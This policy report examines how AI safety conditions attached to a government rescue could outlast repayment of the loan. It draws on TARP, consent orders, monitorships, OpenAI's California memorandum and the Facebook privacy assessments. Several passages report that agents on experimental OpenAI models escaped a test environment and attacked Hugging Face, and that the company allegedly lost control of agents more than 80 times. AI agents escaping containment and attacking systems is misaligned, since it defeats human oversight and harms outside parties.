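# Independent Monitors and Twenty-Year Consent Orders: Enforcing AI Rescue Conditions After the Money Is Repaid

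## Why rescue conditions end with repayment, and what monitors and consent orders are

In a rescue, a government gives public money, credit or a guarantee to a company that could not otherwise meet its obligations. Governments usually attach conditions, such as limits on executive pay or dividends. A government that rescued a developer of advanced AI could likewise ask for safety measures, such as tests before a model's release or a right for outside evaluators to inspect the company's work. The company would accept them because it needed the money.

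While the company owes money, the lender can enforce rescue conditions by declaring a default, holding back the next instalment or refusing a waiver. Once the company has repaid, the lender can do none of these things. This hardly matters for conditions such as a pay limit, which protects the public's investment, because after repayment there is no investment left to protect. But a safety condition protects people outside the deal, and repaying the loan does not reduce the risk that a powerful model poses to them. That risk may well be higher by then, since a company that can repay early is probably growing again.

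American regulators and prosecutors can also bind a company for years without relying on a debt, mainly through long orders that the company agrees to and outside monitors who check whether it complies. The record of these tools at Facebook, Volkswagen and Boeing is the best available evidence on whether safety conditions could outlast a rescue loan.

### The bank repayments of 2009

The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which the US government set up during the 2008 financial crisis, shows how quickly conditions can lapse. Through its first scheme, the Capital Purchase Program, the Treasury put $204.9 billion into 707 financial institutions, according to *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by SIGTARP, the programme's special inspector general. The scheme was nominally for healthy banks, but Citigroup was close to failure within weeks of joining, and it and Bank of America each received a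 further $20 billion. In return, the Treasury took mostly preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and typically carries no vote, and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Strictly speaking, this was an investment rather than a loan, but the banks could buy the preferred stock back, and officials and bankers called that repayment.

The original contracts barred repayment for three years, unless a bank raised new share capital worth at least a quarter of the Treasury's investment. Congress removed the wait on 17 February 2009 through the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which required the Treasury, after consulting the bank's regulator, to let any recipient repay at any time and from any source of funds. The act also amended the executive pay rules to require each recipient to meet pay standards while any obligation from the assistance "remains outstanding",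 according to Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020). The official text on govinfo excludes any period in which the government holds only warrants, so the limits could end while the public still had a financial interest in the bank.

The Treasury issued its detailed pay rule on 15 June 2009. At institutions that had received more than $500 million, the limit on pay applied to the five most senior executives and the 20 next most highly paid employees, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Interim Final Rule on TARP Standards for Compensation and Corporate Governance*. At companies with "exceptional assistance", including Citigroup and Bank of America, a new official called the Special Master also had to approve each payment to those 25 people and the pay structure for all executive officers and the 100 best-paid employees, according to the department's *Executive Compensation Program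 Overview*.

On 17 June, two days after the rule appeared, nine of the largest banks repaid a combined $66.7 billion and left the programme. JPMorgan Chase returned $25 billion, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley returned $10 billion each. The rule cannot have prompted the repayments, because the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2009) had announced on 9 June that ten large institutions could repay $68 billion. The tenth was Northern Trust, with $1.58 billion (PBS News, 2009). But the banks had known since the February act that pay limits were coming and that repayment would end them.

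The weaker banks took longer. In November 2009 the Federal Reserve offered them a fast exit if they issued at least $1 of new common stock for every $2 they repaid. For Bank of America that meant $22.5 billion of new stock. The bank sent in 11 proposals in four weeks, all below that figure. One offered partial repayment on the understanding that the Treasury would lift the "exceptional assistance" label, which would also end the Special Master's control over pay. The regulators relaxed the ratio, and Bank of America sold $19.3 billion of stock and repaid $45 billion on 9 December. Citigroup repaid $20 billion and Wells Fargo $25 billion on 23 December. Including the June payments, banks repaid about $157 billion in little more than six months.

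It is hard to say how much of this was about pay. Citigroup's chief executive, Vikram Pandit, told the auditors that escaping the pay limits was one factor, and Hyde (2012), who directed the audit, repeated this in testimony to the Senate. Bank of America's executives called it one of many factors. The banks also feared the stigma of being the last large institution on public support, and markets were punishing those that stayed. The auditors concluded that regulators had relaxed their own criteria within weeks, partly under pressure from banks that wanted to avoid the pay rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of those regulators, rejected the criticism and argued that waiting for better terms would have been riskier.

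The Treasury wanted the banks out as well. It pressed them to raise private capital early and urged at least one, Wells Fargo, to repay faster. This makes it harder to enforce safety conditions through a rescue loan, because the lender has its own reasons to want the money back soon and may readily give up the conditions.

One pay condition did survive a repayment. Sheila Bair, who then chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, worried that Citigroup's request to end a federal guarantee on some of its assets was "all about compensation". The agreement ending the guarantee therefore provided for the Federal Reserve to review the pay of Citigroup's 30 top earners during 2010. The example is imperfect because the review covered only one year and the Treasury still owned Citigroup common stock for most of it. But the method is instructive, because the regulators put the condition into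 a separate agreement while the bank still needed their consent to leave the guarantee.

### Orders, agreements and the people who check them

A consent order is an agency order whose terms the company has agreed to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, routinely issues such orders, often for twenty years. Its 2012 privacy order against Facebook was a consent order, although commentators often describe it as a court decree.

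A consent decree is also a negotiated settlement, but a court enters it as its own judgment, and the judge can punish a breach as contempt. With an agency order, the agency must bring a new case before a court will impose penalties. The distinction is not always clear. When the FTC announced a second Facebook settlement in July 2019, it sent the order to a federal court, because stipulated orders of this type gain the force of law when a judge approves and signs them (FTC 2019). The court approved the order in April 2020, so this report calls it the 2020 order.

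Prosecutors can also hold a company to conditions. In a plea agreement, the company admits a crime, and the court can add probation, during which the company must meet set conditions or face the judge again. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge but later drop it if the company keeps the agreed terms. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors agree not to pursue a charge while the company keeps its terms, and a court has little or no role. Even under a deferred prosecution agreement, the judge's powers are narrow. In Boeing's case, a federal appeals court agreed in December 2023 that the trial judge could not substantively revise what the company and the government had signed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page for *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

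Repaying a loan does not end any of these instruments. But the ones at Facebook, Volkswagen and Boeing each began with an accusation that the company had broken the law, and a company that needs a rescue may not have broken any law.

Someone also has to check that the company keeps to the terms. A monitor is an outsider, paid by the company, who does this and reports to the government or a court. Having the company pay saves taxpayers money but raises a worry about capture, meaning that the monitor comes to favour those who choose, pay or inform the monitor. A monitorship that goes as planned ends with a certification, the monitor's statement that the company has met its obligations.

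An assessor has a narrower job. Under the FTC's privacy orders, the assessor is an outside firm that examines the company's privacy programme every two years. Sometimes the assessor gives only an attestation, which is an opinion on whether management has described its controls fairly and does not prove that the controls work. The 2020 order tries to address this by requiring the assessor to do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not to rely primarily on what Facebook's management asserts.

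A compliance consultant is an outside adviser the company hires. The consultant may do much of the same work as a monitor, but with less independence.

### Facebook, Volkswagen and Boeing compared

The table lists the three companies' main settlements. Volkswagen's plea agreement and consent decrees share a row because the same person oversaw compliance with both.

| Company and instrument | Length | Who chose the overseer | To whom the overseer reported | How it ended |
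|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 order (FTC consent order) | 20 years | Facebook chose the assessor, with FTC approval | FTC | The 2020 order replaced it |
| Facebook, 2020 order (court-approved settlement) | 20 years | Facebook proposes an assessor; the FTC can approve or remove it | Privacy committee of Facebook's board, every quarter; FTC, every two years | Term runs to 2040 |
| Volkswagen, 2017 plea agreement and consent decrees | 3 years for the monitor | Justice Department, from candidates Volkswagen proposed | Justice Department; environmental regulators under the decrees | Monitor's certification in 2020 |
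| Boeing, 2021 deferred prosecution agreement | 3 years | No monitor | Boeing itself reported to the Justice Department | Justice Department found a breach in May 2024 |
| Boeing, 2024 plea agreement | 3 years' probation, as proposed | Justice Department was to choose a monitor | Justice Department, as proposed | Court rejected the agreement in December 2024 |
| Boeing, 2025 non-prosecution agreement | From 29 May 2025 | Boeing retains a compliance consultant | Boeing and the Justice Department | Court dismissed the criminal charge in November 2025 |

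Boeing never had a court-supervised monitor under its agreements over the 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, though it is often cited as an example of a company that did. The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021 and deferred the prosecution in the same filing, without a monitor. The mistake probably comes from the July 2024 plea agreement, which did provide for one. The court rejected that agreement on 5 December 2024, before any monitor could start work, and the settlement that followed in May 2025 provides only for a compliance consultant. When the judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, some of the victims' families asked the appeals court to intervene.

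Larry D. Thompson became Volkswagen's independent monitor in June 2017 for a three-year term, according to *Independent monitor*, a page in the company's annual report. He served both as compliance monitor under the plea agreement with the Justice Department and as compliance auditor under separate decrees with the federal Environmental Protection Agency and the State of California.

Facebook has the only twenty-year term in the table, and its overseer is an assessor rather than a full monitor. The one full monitor in the table served for three years. So none of these companies has had both a strong monitor and a very long order, the combination a rescued AI developer might need. A long order can also be broken or replaced early. The FTC alleged that Facebook began violating its 2012 order within months of the order becoming final, and the agency replaced the order within eight years.

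### The AI rescue debate in late 2026

As of late November 2026 the US government had not rescued an AI developer, and the public argument was mostly about whether it ever should. Industry's requests so far fall short of a rescue. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a partisan campaign letter, lists several from OpenAI: its finance chief's call for a federal "backstop" for data-centre debt (which she withdrew within a day), a request to the White House for tax credits and loans, and an offer to give the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company. A stake has no repayment date, but the government can sell it, as the Treasury did with its Citigroup common stock within about fifteen months. In late October, Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* described a draft House resolution, not yet introduced, led by the Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine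 Waters. Under it, Congress would refuse additional funds or exceptional regulatory support to companies facing collapse through their exposure to AI. Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'* reported that Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, demanded "not one dollar more" for the industry during a sharp fall in technology shares in November. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), an opinion article he co-wrote in August, had already made the political case. Opposition comes from the right too. In another opinion piece, the conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz says lenders and investors should bear any losses and objects to President Trump's suggestion of a federal stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's opinion piece *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* calls a permitting bill that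 the Senate passed in November a covert bailout, while conceding that no clause in it makes taxpayers responsible for bailing out AI companies.

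## Choosing a legal form that outlasts the loan

A court cannot supervise a company just because the government has lent it money. A judge can enter a consent decree only to settle a dispute that the court has power to hear. A rescue on its own involves no dispute, because the company and the government both agree to the loan and its conditions. The government therefore needs either a genuine legal claim against the company or a legal form that does not require one.

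### What a court needs before it can enter a decree

The main rules come from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Firefighters v. Cleveland*, also called *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland*. The city had agreed to settle a discrimination case over promotions in its fire department. The decree required it to promote firefighters in pairs, one from a list of minority candidates and one from a list of the others. Local 93, a firefighters' union that had joined the case, objected that a court could not approve a consent decree with terms it had no power to order after a trial.

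The Court rejected that argument but set limits. A decree must resolve a dispute within the court's subject-matter jurisdiction, meaning the types of case the court may hear. The decree's terms must fall within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law on which the complaint relies. The parties cannot agree to break that law or to impose duties on anyone who has not consented. Within these limits, they can agree to more than a judge could have ordered after a trial, because the obligations come from their agreement.

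This gives a rescuing government an opportunity, because a company short of cash may accept terms the government could never win in court. But the complaint limits what the decree can cover. If it alleges only that a developer misled users about privacy, a decree can cover the developer's handling of personal data, but a duty to test models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks would be hard to include. So the government has to write the complaint with the safety conditions in mind.

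The government can file a complaint and a proposed consent decree together. According to the Eleventh Circuit's opinion in United States v. City of Hialeah, the Justice Department negotiated a settlement with the city, then filed its discrimination complaint and asked the court to approve the decree on the same day in June 1994. A rescue could follow the same sequence, though the complaint would still have to allege a real breach of the law.

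A settlement can also fail later if the court closes the case without keeping the power to enforce it. This happened in Kokkonen v. Guardian Life (1994, reproduced on FindLaw), where an insurer and a former agent settled a contract dispute near the end of a trial. The judge's dismissal order did not mention the settlement. When the two sides later disagreed about whether the agent had to return some files, the judge enforced the settlement under the court's "inherent power". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. A federal court can enforce such a settlement if its order contains the terms or expressly retains jurisdiction over them. Otherwise the parties must go to state court, unless there is a separate basis for federal jurisdiction. Safety conditions in a side letter would therefore not be enough. The decree itself should contain them and state that the court keeps jurisdiction for the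 whole term.

A decree is worth this trouble because it is easier to enforce than a private contract, even apart from the threat of contempt. A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court opinion lists several reasons, taken partly from a brief by the National League of Cities: a court can interpret and oversee complicated terms over many years, the party seeking enforcement has fewer facts to prove, and one court can hear all the disputes.

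### Contracts, agency orders, statutes and bankruptcy plans

The simplest alternative is a loan contract with a survival clause, which keeps certain duties in force after repayment. The company only has to sign it and need not have done anything wrong, and the duties can last as long as the parties agree. If the company breaks the contract, the Justice Department can sue in federal court, because a federal statute gives those courts power to hear civil suits brought by the United States.

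The contract's weakness is its remedies. Damages compensate the injured party for its loss, and a lender that has been repaid with interest loses little when the company skips a safety test. The parties can set damages in advance, but courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that is out of proportion to the likely loss. A judge can instead order the company to do what it promised, but that order is discretionary and may come after the company has released the model.

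Violating an FTC consent order carries a penalty, but the agency must first accuse the company of acting deceptively or unfairly, and must have reason to believe that it did. Being short of money is not grounds for either accusation. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

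However, a developer that promised strict safety controls and did not apply them might qualify. The California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes this type of allegation against OpenAI. It alleges that the company assured the public that it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that AI agents had escaped. The FTC is investigating similar questions. According to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, the agency served formal demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. These demands do not establish that either company broke the law.

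The order would usually last twenty years, so it would continue after the loan is repaid. If the company breaches the order, the FTC can refer the case to the Justice Department, which can ask a federal court for civil penalties. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. Members of the public cannot enforce the order. The order's terms should relate to the alleged misconduct, so a testing duty would suit a complaint about false safety claims much better than a limit on executive pay would.

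Congress could remove the need for an accusation by passing a statute that applies to any AI company that accepts rescue money. The statute could set the duties, the penalties and a fixed term. Unlike the 2009 pay limits at rescued banks, the safety duties could last twenty years from the date of the loan, even if the company repaid it sooner.

Even then, Congress could not have a federal court approve a decree between parties who had no dispute. A safer act would let an agency issue an order when the company takes the money, and let the Justice Department sue for penalties if the company breaches the order. A consent decree could then settle the first enforcement case. The main drawback is that Congress would have to pass the act before or during the rescue, and a later Congress could repeal it.

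California's frontier AI law, SB 53, binds developers whether or not they owe the state money. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation. But the developers write the frameworks themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the law is narrower than its older internal policy, partly because it applies mainly to models that OpenAI deploys externally. A rescue statute would have to set the minimum duties itself, or the company could satisfy the law by promising less.

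A bankruptcy court offers another route. In Chapter 11, a company restructures its debts under court protection while it keeps operating. A government that finances the restructuring could insist on safety terms in the plan. The plan binds the company once the court confirms it, and the government or another party with an interest can ask the court to order compliance. If the company seriously defaults, the court can also dismiss the case or convert it to a liquidation, though liquidating a company over a missed safety test would be extreme.

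Chapter 11 is a poor fit for a duty that lasts twenty years. Plans usually include a clause saying that the bankruptcy court retains jurisdiction, but the clause cannot give the court power it would otherwise lack. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware, where many large companies file, requires a "close nexus" between a later dispute and the plan. A duty to test models may have little connection with paying creditors. The court also normally closes the case once the company has carried out the plan. And governments often rescue companies to keep them out of bankruptcy.

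### OpenAI's memorandum with California

A state attorney general can set conditions when a company needs the office's approval, or at least its agreement not to object. In October 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. California's attorney general had strong bargaining power because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and the office supervises charitable assets. The office would not have the same power over a developer without a charitable parent.

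The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records what OpenAI conceded in return for the attorney general's promise not to object. Its main safety terms are about who makes decisions:

- On safety and security issues, the for-profit company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
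- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend all of the company's board meetings.
- OpenAI will continue to take steps to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

None of these terms sets a test that a model must pass, so the attorney general depends on the committee to make good decisions.

The memorandum also entitles the state to information. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The attorney general can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to review the transactions that require 21 days' notice. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff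 must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to report safety incidents.

A rescue that changed control of the company would trigger the 21-day notice. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, although the office reserves its other legal rights.

The memorandum's strongest feature is that it has no end date and ends only if both parties agree in writing. But two important terms could lapse earlier. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and veto changes such as a sale of the company, only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board can decide to give up.

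Enforcement is weaker because the document sets no penalty and appoints no monitor, although the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute. A judge could order compliance, but OpenAI would risk contempt only if it then disobeyed. The memorandum also defines its parties as the attorney general and the nonprofit, not the company that builds the models, so the state might have to act against the nonprofit and rely on the nonprofit's control of the company.

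Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, set similar conditions. Under the conditions described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two nonprofit directors must be off the company's board within a year, and the attorney general will receive advance notice of significant governance changes. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to a November update from Not For Private Gain.

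### The memorandum's first year

The conditions faced a serious test in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In its September review, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. It did find evidence that the committee had used its powers. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and had met no resistance.

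The coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee consists of part-time directors. It also pointed out that OpenAI had never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" issues. The committee's right of approval covers only those decisions.

The nonprofit filled one gap on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as its second director with no seat on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that this was about six weeks before the deadline and that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and also criticises OpenAI for dissolving safety teams.

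The campaigners sometimes read the memorandum more strictly than it is written. Their report card says that the nonprofit must properly staff and resource the safety committee. The memorandum says only that the company must provide the resources the nonprofit reasonably requires, and that the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. Because so many directors sit on both boards, such a disagreement may never arise.

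When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, he relied on other laws. He announced an investigation and served a subpoena in September, then sued on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The first page of his complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas the memorandum sets none. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

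The complaint also shows how little the memorandum's meetings and notices may reveal. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem. He said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

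If the two sides settle, the lawsuit could produce a stronger instrument than the memorandum. Unlike a rescue, the lawsuit involves a dispute for a court to resolve, and the complaint already concerns testing and monitoring. A judgment on agreed terms could therefore include detailed safety duties that a court can enforce.

### A $20 billion loan repaid in year three

Suppose the Treasury lends a developer $20 billion on the condition that it limit executive pay, let an outside evaluator test each model before release, and report serious safety incidents to the government within three days. In year three the developer raises private capital and repays the loan, much as the large banks did in 2009. In year four it releases a model without the outside test and raises executive pay above the limit.

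The table shows what the government could still enforce. It assumes that the drafters included all three conditions wherever the legal form allowed it.

| Legal form | Pay limit in year four | Testing and incident reports in year four | Who can enforce | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan agreement | No | No | Nobody | None |
| Contract with a survival clause | Yes | Yes | Treasury, through the Justice Department | Order to comply, or damages that may be small |
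| FTC consent order | Probably not, as pay is unrelated to the complaint | Yes, if the complaint concerns safety | FTC and Justice Department | Civil penalties and an injunction |
| New statute with a fixed term | Yes | Yes | Justice Department or an agency that Congress names | Penalties set by Congress, and contempt if there is a decree |
| Chapter 11 plan | Doubtful after the company completes the plan | Doubtful after the company completes the plan | Government or another interested party, in bankruptcy court | Order to comply |
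| State attorney general's memorandum | Yes, if the state had grounds to ask for it | Yes | State attorney general | State court order, but no set penalty |

A developer may not obey a condition just because it is enforceable. At the 2025 maximum, an FTC penalty for one continuing violation would be about $19.4 million over a full year, or roughly 0.1% of the original loan. The total would be much larger if a court counted each affected user separately, but the developer might take that risk. A new statute could set the penalty in proportion to the rescue. For example, a penalty of 1% of the loan for each untested release would be $200 million.

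A new statute is the best fit for this example, because it does not require accusing the developer of anything and can carry a serious penalty. If Congress does not act but regulators have a credible complaint about safety, the next best choice is an FTC order or court decree that the developer accepts at the same time as the loan. Without such a complaint, the government would have to rely on a contract with a survival clause, plus any conditions that a state can add. The forms can be combined, so the Treasury could put the pay limit in the contract and leave the testing duty to an FTC order.

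The developer would have to sign all of these documents before it received the first instalment, while it still needed the money. A rescue might allow only days or weeks to prepare them, whereas Bonta's office had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's restructuring plans by the time it announced the company's concessions, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The government would therefore need to draft the terms before any developer asked for help.

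## Writing conditions that can be tested: the Facebook privacy assessments

A government that drafts its safety terms before a rescue also has to word them so that an outsider can tell whether the company is meeting them. A duty to "maintain a reasonable safety programme" is hard to check, because two competent reviewers could disagree about what is reasonable.

The FTC's 2012 order imposed a very similar duty on Facebook. The company had to keep a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. It also had to obtain outside assessments every two years. The first was due in early 2013, according to *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group whose complaints helped bring about the order. EPIC later used freedom of information law to obtain many of the assessment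 records.

### How an assessment under the 2012 order worked

Facebook chose PwC, the accounting firm also known as PricewaterhouseCoopers, as its assessor. An assessment went through these steps:

1. Facebook wrote its own privacy programme. It had nine assertions, which were broad statements about how the company protected privacy, and 61 controls, which were the policies and procedures behind them, according to a letter to the FTC that EPIC (2018) obtained.
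2. Facebook's managers stated in writing that the programme met the order and that the controls worked. They judged this by criteria specific to Facebook.
3. PwC interviewed employees, observed processes in person or online, and tested the controls on Facebook's list.
4. PwC gave its opinion on the managers' statement.
5. The FTC received the report and could ask questions about it.

PwC did a lot of work. In a letter accompanying the first report, Facebook (2013) told the FTC that PwC had spent fifteen weeks at its headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. PwC described how it had tested each control and pointed out some that Facebook could improve.

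Facebook chose both the privacy controls and the criteria for assessing them. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants*, which the FTC released in 2018, covers the two years to 11 February 2017. It describes PwC's task as examining "Management's Assertion" on the basis of "Company-specific criteria". The report from two years earlier used the same wording. PwC did give an opinion on whether the controls worked, but judged them only against Facebook's criteria.

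The FTC noticed some gaps in PwC's assessments. In June 2015 it wrote to Facebook that PwC had excluded "independently operated affiliates" and had not shown how Facebook dealt with the privacy effects of buying other companies. It raised similar concerns in June 2017. According to EPIC, the agency then accepted written assurances from Facebook and PwC without further inquiry.

### Why PwC's 2017 report missed Cambridge Analytica

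Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a quiz app that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. The app also collected data about their friends, and Kogan passed the data of as many as 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook knew about this in 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. PwC's next report, which covered 2015 and 2016, concluded that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information.

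One control helps explain how PwC could reach this conclusion. PwC recorded in both 2015 and 2017 that Facebook required developers to agree to its terms and policies before they used certain non-public data. Facebook could meet that standard even if a developer then broke the terms, as Kogan did. To catch him, a reviewer would have had to sample apps, check what data they collected and trace where it went. The published pages do not show PwC doing this, although the FTC redacted many of them.

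PwC worked from the managers' statement, documentation of Facebook's controls, and interviews with employees. The statement also assured PwC that Facebook had identified its foreseeable privacy risks and assessed its safeguards against them, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018).

The public record does not show whether Facebook told PwC about Kogan's data transfer or whether PwC could inspect Facebook's algorithms or source code. The contract between the two companies is not public, and PwC declined to comment when the report came out.

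The order was badly designed whether or not Facebook told PwC about the transfer. If Facebook did not, it withheld a serious incident from its assessor, and the assessment depended too much on the company's candour. If Facebook did, the scope of the assessment was narrow enough for PwC to give a favourable opinion anyway.

PwC was much more critical in its 2019 report, which covered the period from 2017 to February 2019. It found that Facebook had not properly authorised app developers and had no adequate procedure for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders. It also criticised Facebook's staff training and vetting of new products. PwC could not complete its work, but wrote that it would otherwise have found the controls not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

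PwC gave Facebook this report on 6 June 2019, more than a year after the scandal became public and the FTC began investigating, so it came too late to serve as a warning. It shows that an attestation can produce an unfavourable result, but it is not clear why PwC's view changed. Facebook's controls may have got worse, or PwC may have examined them more closely because Facebook was already under scrutiny.

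### The case against attestation, and the case for it

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised FTC assessments in 2016. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, an assessor evaluates whether managers' claims are true, but many policymakers wrongly believe this is as rigorous as a formal audit. An auditor would measure the company against criteria set in advance. *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that PwC appeared to concede the difference to The New York Times.

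Hoofnagle examined assessments of Google and of TRENDnet, which sold home security cameras. PwC's first report on Google was only about 30 pages long, though the company's business ranged from search to self-driving cars. Hoofnagle found "not a whiff of noncompliance" in what Google submitted. Yet in the same period Google faced accusations of intercepting people's internet traffic and scanning their emails, according to the Daily Herald's *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy*.

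Megan Gray, a Stanford fellow who had also worked at the FTC, gave a more detailed critique in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018). She borrowed a security expert's comparison, in which the company designs its own high-jump bar, describes how it will jump over it and then jumps, while the assessor merely confirms the jump. Another expert she quoted said that an assessor might check whether a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor would try to set up an account with a weak one.

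Gray warned that even the word "test" can mislead. In the language of auditors, an "inquiry test" may consist of asking employees whether the managers' statements are true. She also found several important checks missing from the published assessments of Google and Facebook:

- The assessors did not appear to map where personal data went inside and outside the company.
- They did not appear to check whether users understood and agreed to what the companies did with their data.
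- They seemed to look only at the official privacy policy, although executives made many other promises about privacy.
- They did not appear to discuss known violations, even those that happened during the period under review.

Some of this may be in the redacted pages, which Gray could not see. She described her paper as a work in progress, and the FTC said it represented only her personal opinion.

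Gray pointed out that the FTC also had other options. Its orders required companies to keep any material that called their compliance into question and to answer relevant inquiries within ten days, so the agency could have carried out its own assessment. In a 2014 settlement with a lender, Consumer Portfolio Services, the FTC secured access to the outside monitor's staff and working papers. A similar clause in Facebook's order would have let the FTC see what PwC had done.

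There are reasonable arguments for attestation. It spares a small agency from paying to supervise very large companies, and an FTC spokeswoman said in 2018 that the agency could enforce its orders "effectively and efficiently". PwC tested controls as well as reading policies. Criteria written for one company can suit its products better than a general checklist, and accountants' professional rules allow them. Gray herself accepted that a sufficiently detailed attestation would look very much like an audit.

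However, a weak attestation can do more harm than none, because the company may use it as a defence. FTC commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented in a 2015 case against LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft. In Gray's summary, her view was that the FTC should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. A government that wants to keep the attestation format should therefore set the criteria itself and say in the order that a favourable opinion does not prove compliance.

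### What the 2020 order changed

The replacement order came with a $5 billion penalty. The table compares its main checks on Facebook with those in the 2012 order.

| Check | 2012 order | 2020 order |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's evidence | Managers' statement, plus interviews and tests of the controls Facebook listed | Mainly the assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing |
| FTC's power over the assessor | Approves the choice | Approves the choice and can end the appointment |
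| Board of directors | No privacy committee required | Independent privacy committee meets the assessor every quarter without management |
| Chief executive | No personal certification | Certifies the privacy programme every quarter and overall compliance every year |
| Incidents | No routine reports | Report within 30 days if an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users |

Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), the FTC's three-member majority, explained in *In re Facebook, Inc* that they wanted several overlapping checks so that if one failed, another might still reveal the problem. They also tried to protect the board's privacy committee from Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Facebook's votes. Shareholders can remove a member for good-faith work on the committee only with two-thirds of the votes, more than he has. Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must sign separate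 certifications, and a false one can bring civil or criminal penalties.

Facebook must also review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before it launches. The written review must list safeguards that would have reduced a risk but that Facebook decided not to use, so an assessor can question a decision without first having to discover that an alternative existed. The assessor and Zuckerberg receive a summary of the reviews every quarter, and the FTC can ask for it. The Justice Department is entitled to the same reports and has the same monitoring rights under the order that the FTC (2019) filed in court.

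In a fact sheet, the FTC said the assessor must "look under the hood" and not rely solely on what managers say. The order bars the assessor from relying primarily on managers' statements, so the assessor can still use them as supporting evidence. Allowing this seems sensible, because it would be almost impossible to assess a large company without asking its managers anything.

Critics told The Hill that the settlement would create a "paper trail" without changing Facebook's business model. The FTC majority replied that the agency could get only what it could win in court or negotiate. It had no power to decide how much data Facebook should collect. A government negotiating a rescue might be able to ask for more.

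### The first assessment under the 2020 order

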